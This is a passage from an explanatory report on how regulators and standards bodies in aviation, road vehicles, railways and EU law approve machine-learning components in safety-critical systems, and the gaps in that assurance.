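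The FAA began with individual products instead of general standards. Its July 2024 roadmap favours existing procedures wherever they work and starts with functions that can do little harm. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". The first approvals will be for learned AI.

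In an early project, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation, and its failure would have only minor effects (level D). Collins described the network's design, conditions for use, training data and test results. The FAA then agreed on what evidence would show that such a network complies with the rules. The agreement doesn't by itself approve a product, but it gives Collins a route to approval.

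Both agencies have worked on a joint standard from the American body SAE (ARP6983) and the European body EUROCAE (ED-324). The draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only networks that are trained by supervised learning and stay fixed in use, up to level C. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

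Approvals are also taking longer than expected. Bezzecchi and colleagues anticipated EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun alerts as a likely first application, followed by traffic detection. AIN (2025) reported in June that the company Daedalean was seeking level C approval for a system that finds other aircraft in camera images. By early December 2026, neither agency appeared to have announced an approval of this kind, and their current policies provide no general route to approval at level A or B.

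### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, one of several standards that carmakers use together, covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (2026) notes that the standard was designed around deterministic software and doesn't account for gaps in an AI system's performance across its enormous range of inputs. For example, a pedestrian detector can miss someone in a dark coat even when no part has failed and the code has no errors.

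ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. It sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Engineers try to discover unknown hazardous scenarios and then make the known ones safe, such as by improving the sensors or restricting where the car drives. Waymo, for example, restricted driving in bad weather after its recall over flooded lanes.

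ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and applies specifically to AI. Developers set safety requirements for the AI component, gather evidence about its data, training and performance, and use it to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, they also have to create artificial rare scenarios to look for gaps in the data and the model. The resulting safety case contains process evidence and statistics, and doesn't need to include a proof that the network recognises every pedestrian.

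These standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. In Europe and many other countries, a national authority must also approve each type of car under UN regulations, which mostly specify what the car has to do. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision as long as the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

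v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. An inspector can test this on a track without knowing whether a written rule or a network detected the vehicle.

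Track tests can cover only a few situations, so authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety analysis. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to confirm this from driving data alone, so in practice it has to rely on other evidence. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in service, was due for a vote in June 2026.

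In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it later finds a safety defect. No federal agency approved the networks in Waymo's taxis before they carried passengers, although states such as California require permits.

Learned components already perform critical functions in cars. Many cars with UN approval for automatic emergency braking use trained networks to recognise pedestrians. The approval authority assesses how the car brakes, for example when a dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h, but does not assess the network separately.

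### Railways and industrial machinery

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and standards for particular industries build on it. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. A table in the software part of its 2010 edition lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. A developer who uses a technique listed as not recommended must justify the choice.

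This entry covers programs that decide while running how to respond to a fault, though engineers sometimes treat it as a ban on neural networks. It does not cover a fixed network that detects people beside a machine. The rest of the standard is a larger obstacle to such a network, because it relies on requirements, design reviews and tests designed for software that people can read. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023, also advised against AI fault correction at its higher levels.

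ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to Class I. They can't fully apply them to Class II, but they can identify the properties it needs and use additional methods to achieve them. For Class III, they don't yet know how to do this. The report also separates AI that makes safety decisions from AI that only helps engineers develop a system. A small decision tree like the one Bastani and colleagues extracted might belong to Class I, while a large neural network that processes camera images would be in Class II at best. Technical reports contain no requirements, but a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

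Public examples of a learned component with a high-integrity safety function are hard to find in either sector. Driverless metros on closed tracks mostly don't need one, because conventional signalling keeps the trains apart.

### Two European laws

Under two EU laws, a manufacturer's duties depend partly on whether people wrote the system's rules. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Act therefore covers a trained pedestrian detector but almost certainly not the 3-of-5 tracking rule.

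But the Act's boundary differs from the one between rule-defined and learned belief formation, because the recital also counts as AI any system that infers from "encoded knowledge". Rakow's toy car infers that an approaching car is fast from statements that people wrote, then simulates its options, so it might well be an AI system under the Act even though nobody trained it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of EASA's latest draft, describes a similar boundary in aviation. A program whose rules are all written into its code and traceable counts as traditional software, but one that draws its own inferences from a knowledge base needs additional scrutiny.

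For most products, the EU AI Act's strict duties apply if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an independent assessment. The duties include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, so the evidence is mainly about process and testing. They were originally due to start for these products on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Most of the duties do not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, but EU lawmakers must take them into account when writing rules for those sectors. EASA's proposal of November 2025 results from this obligation.

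The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For example, a light curtain can stop a press when a worker comes close enough to interrupt its beam, and its maker can assess the product itself if it follows the official European standards. If a camera system with self-evolving behaviour does the same job, its maker needs an independent assessment, however good the test results are.

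The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. It could cover only systems that keep learning in the factory, or it could also include networks whose behaviour evolved during training and then stayed fixed. The narrower reading would exempt nearly all the networks that aviation authorities are prepared to consider. The broader reading would put a network with a dozen weights through a stricter procedure than a hand-written program with 100,000 interacting rules.

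### Life-saving systems that rules keep out

Limits on learned components can lead to more deaths if the alternative is no system. Suppose helicopters hit power lines ten times per million flight hours. A trained detector that prevents eight of these accidents but causes one other would reduce the total from ten to three. But an authority that allows equipment to cause at most one accident per ten million flight hours would have to reject the detector.

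EASA has begun to respond to this problem. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft of June 2026 would give credit for a "net safety benefit". If a developer shows that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This might move some functions from level B to level C, where EASA accepts trained networks. The case for the detector still depends on the figures of eight and one, and the developer must estimate the second figure from tests that may not include the conditions in which the detector fails.

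Cost can also keep useful systems out of use. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, warn that companies may have to prepare different evidence for the FAA and EASA. They think the extra cost could make some safety improvements, such as systems that detect unexpected obstacles, uneconomic. Their employers would benefit from a single procedure for both regulators, but so would smaller companies with less money for paperwork.

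### Beliefs that nobody has checked

A developer can follow every step of an approved process and still produce a network with false beliefs. The FAA has raised this concern about the joint draft standard, which it thinks emphasises the development process over the finished network. The FAA expects developers to measure properties of the network itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, as well as how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The draft standard and EASA's guidance also require performance tests, so the disagreement is about emphasis.

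Even a developer who wants to check the network thoroughly may not know how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. For example, a developer must show that its data are representative. TaxiNet performed much worse in the dark than in bright conditions, and a team that hadn't thought of lighting could have fully documented a set of bright images without realizing that it was unrepresentative.

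Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that better documentation can solve this. Testing alone isn't enough for the most critical systems, so engineers also need a near-complete understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. Careful training and testing can make a network more reliable, but in their view this provides assurance only if it justifies a limit on how often the network fails.

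Traditional certification can also approve software that acts on false beliefs. The Boeing 737 MAX had a hand-written function, MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. In 2018 and 2019, false readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified. Tracing can show that code matches a requirement, but someone still has to notice that the requirement relies on a single sensor.

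*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) calls one source of such problems the semantic gap, a situation in which engineers lack the conditions that normally let them specify completely what a system should do. Open roads create this gap for both rule-defined and learned belief formation, and the crossing goal missing from Uber's software is one result. ISO 21448 gives engineers a procedure for finding omissions, but no test for whether they have found them all.

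Burton and his colleagues describe two further gaps that engineering evidence cannot close. A responsibility gap arises when the normal conditions for holding someone morally responsible for harm are missing, for instance because nobody had enough control over the system or could have foreseen what it would do. A liability gap arises when the normal conditions for compensating victims are missing. If a taxi with a complete safety case injures someone because its network formed a false belief, the victim may have to show that the taxi was defective or that somebody was negligent. That could be difficult if the developer followed every standard and no one can explain why the network formed that belief.
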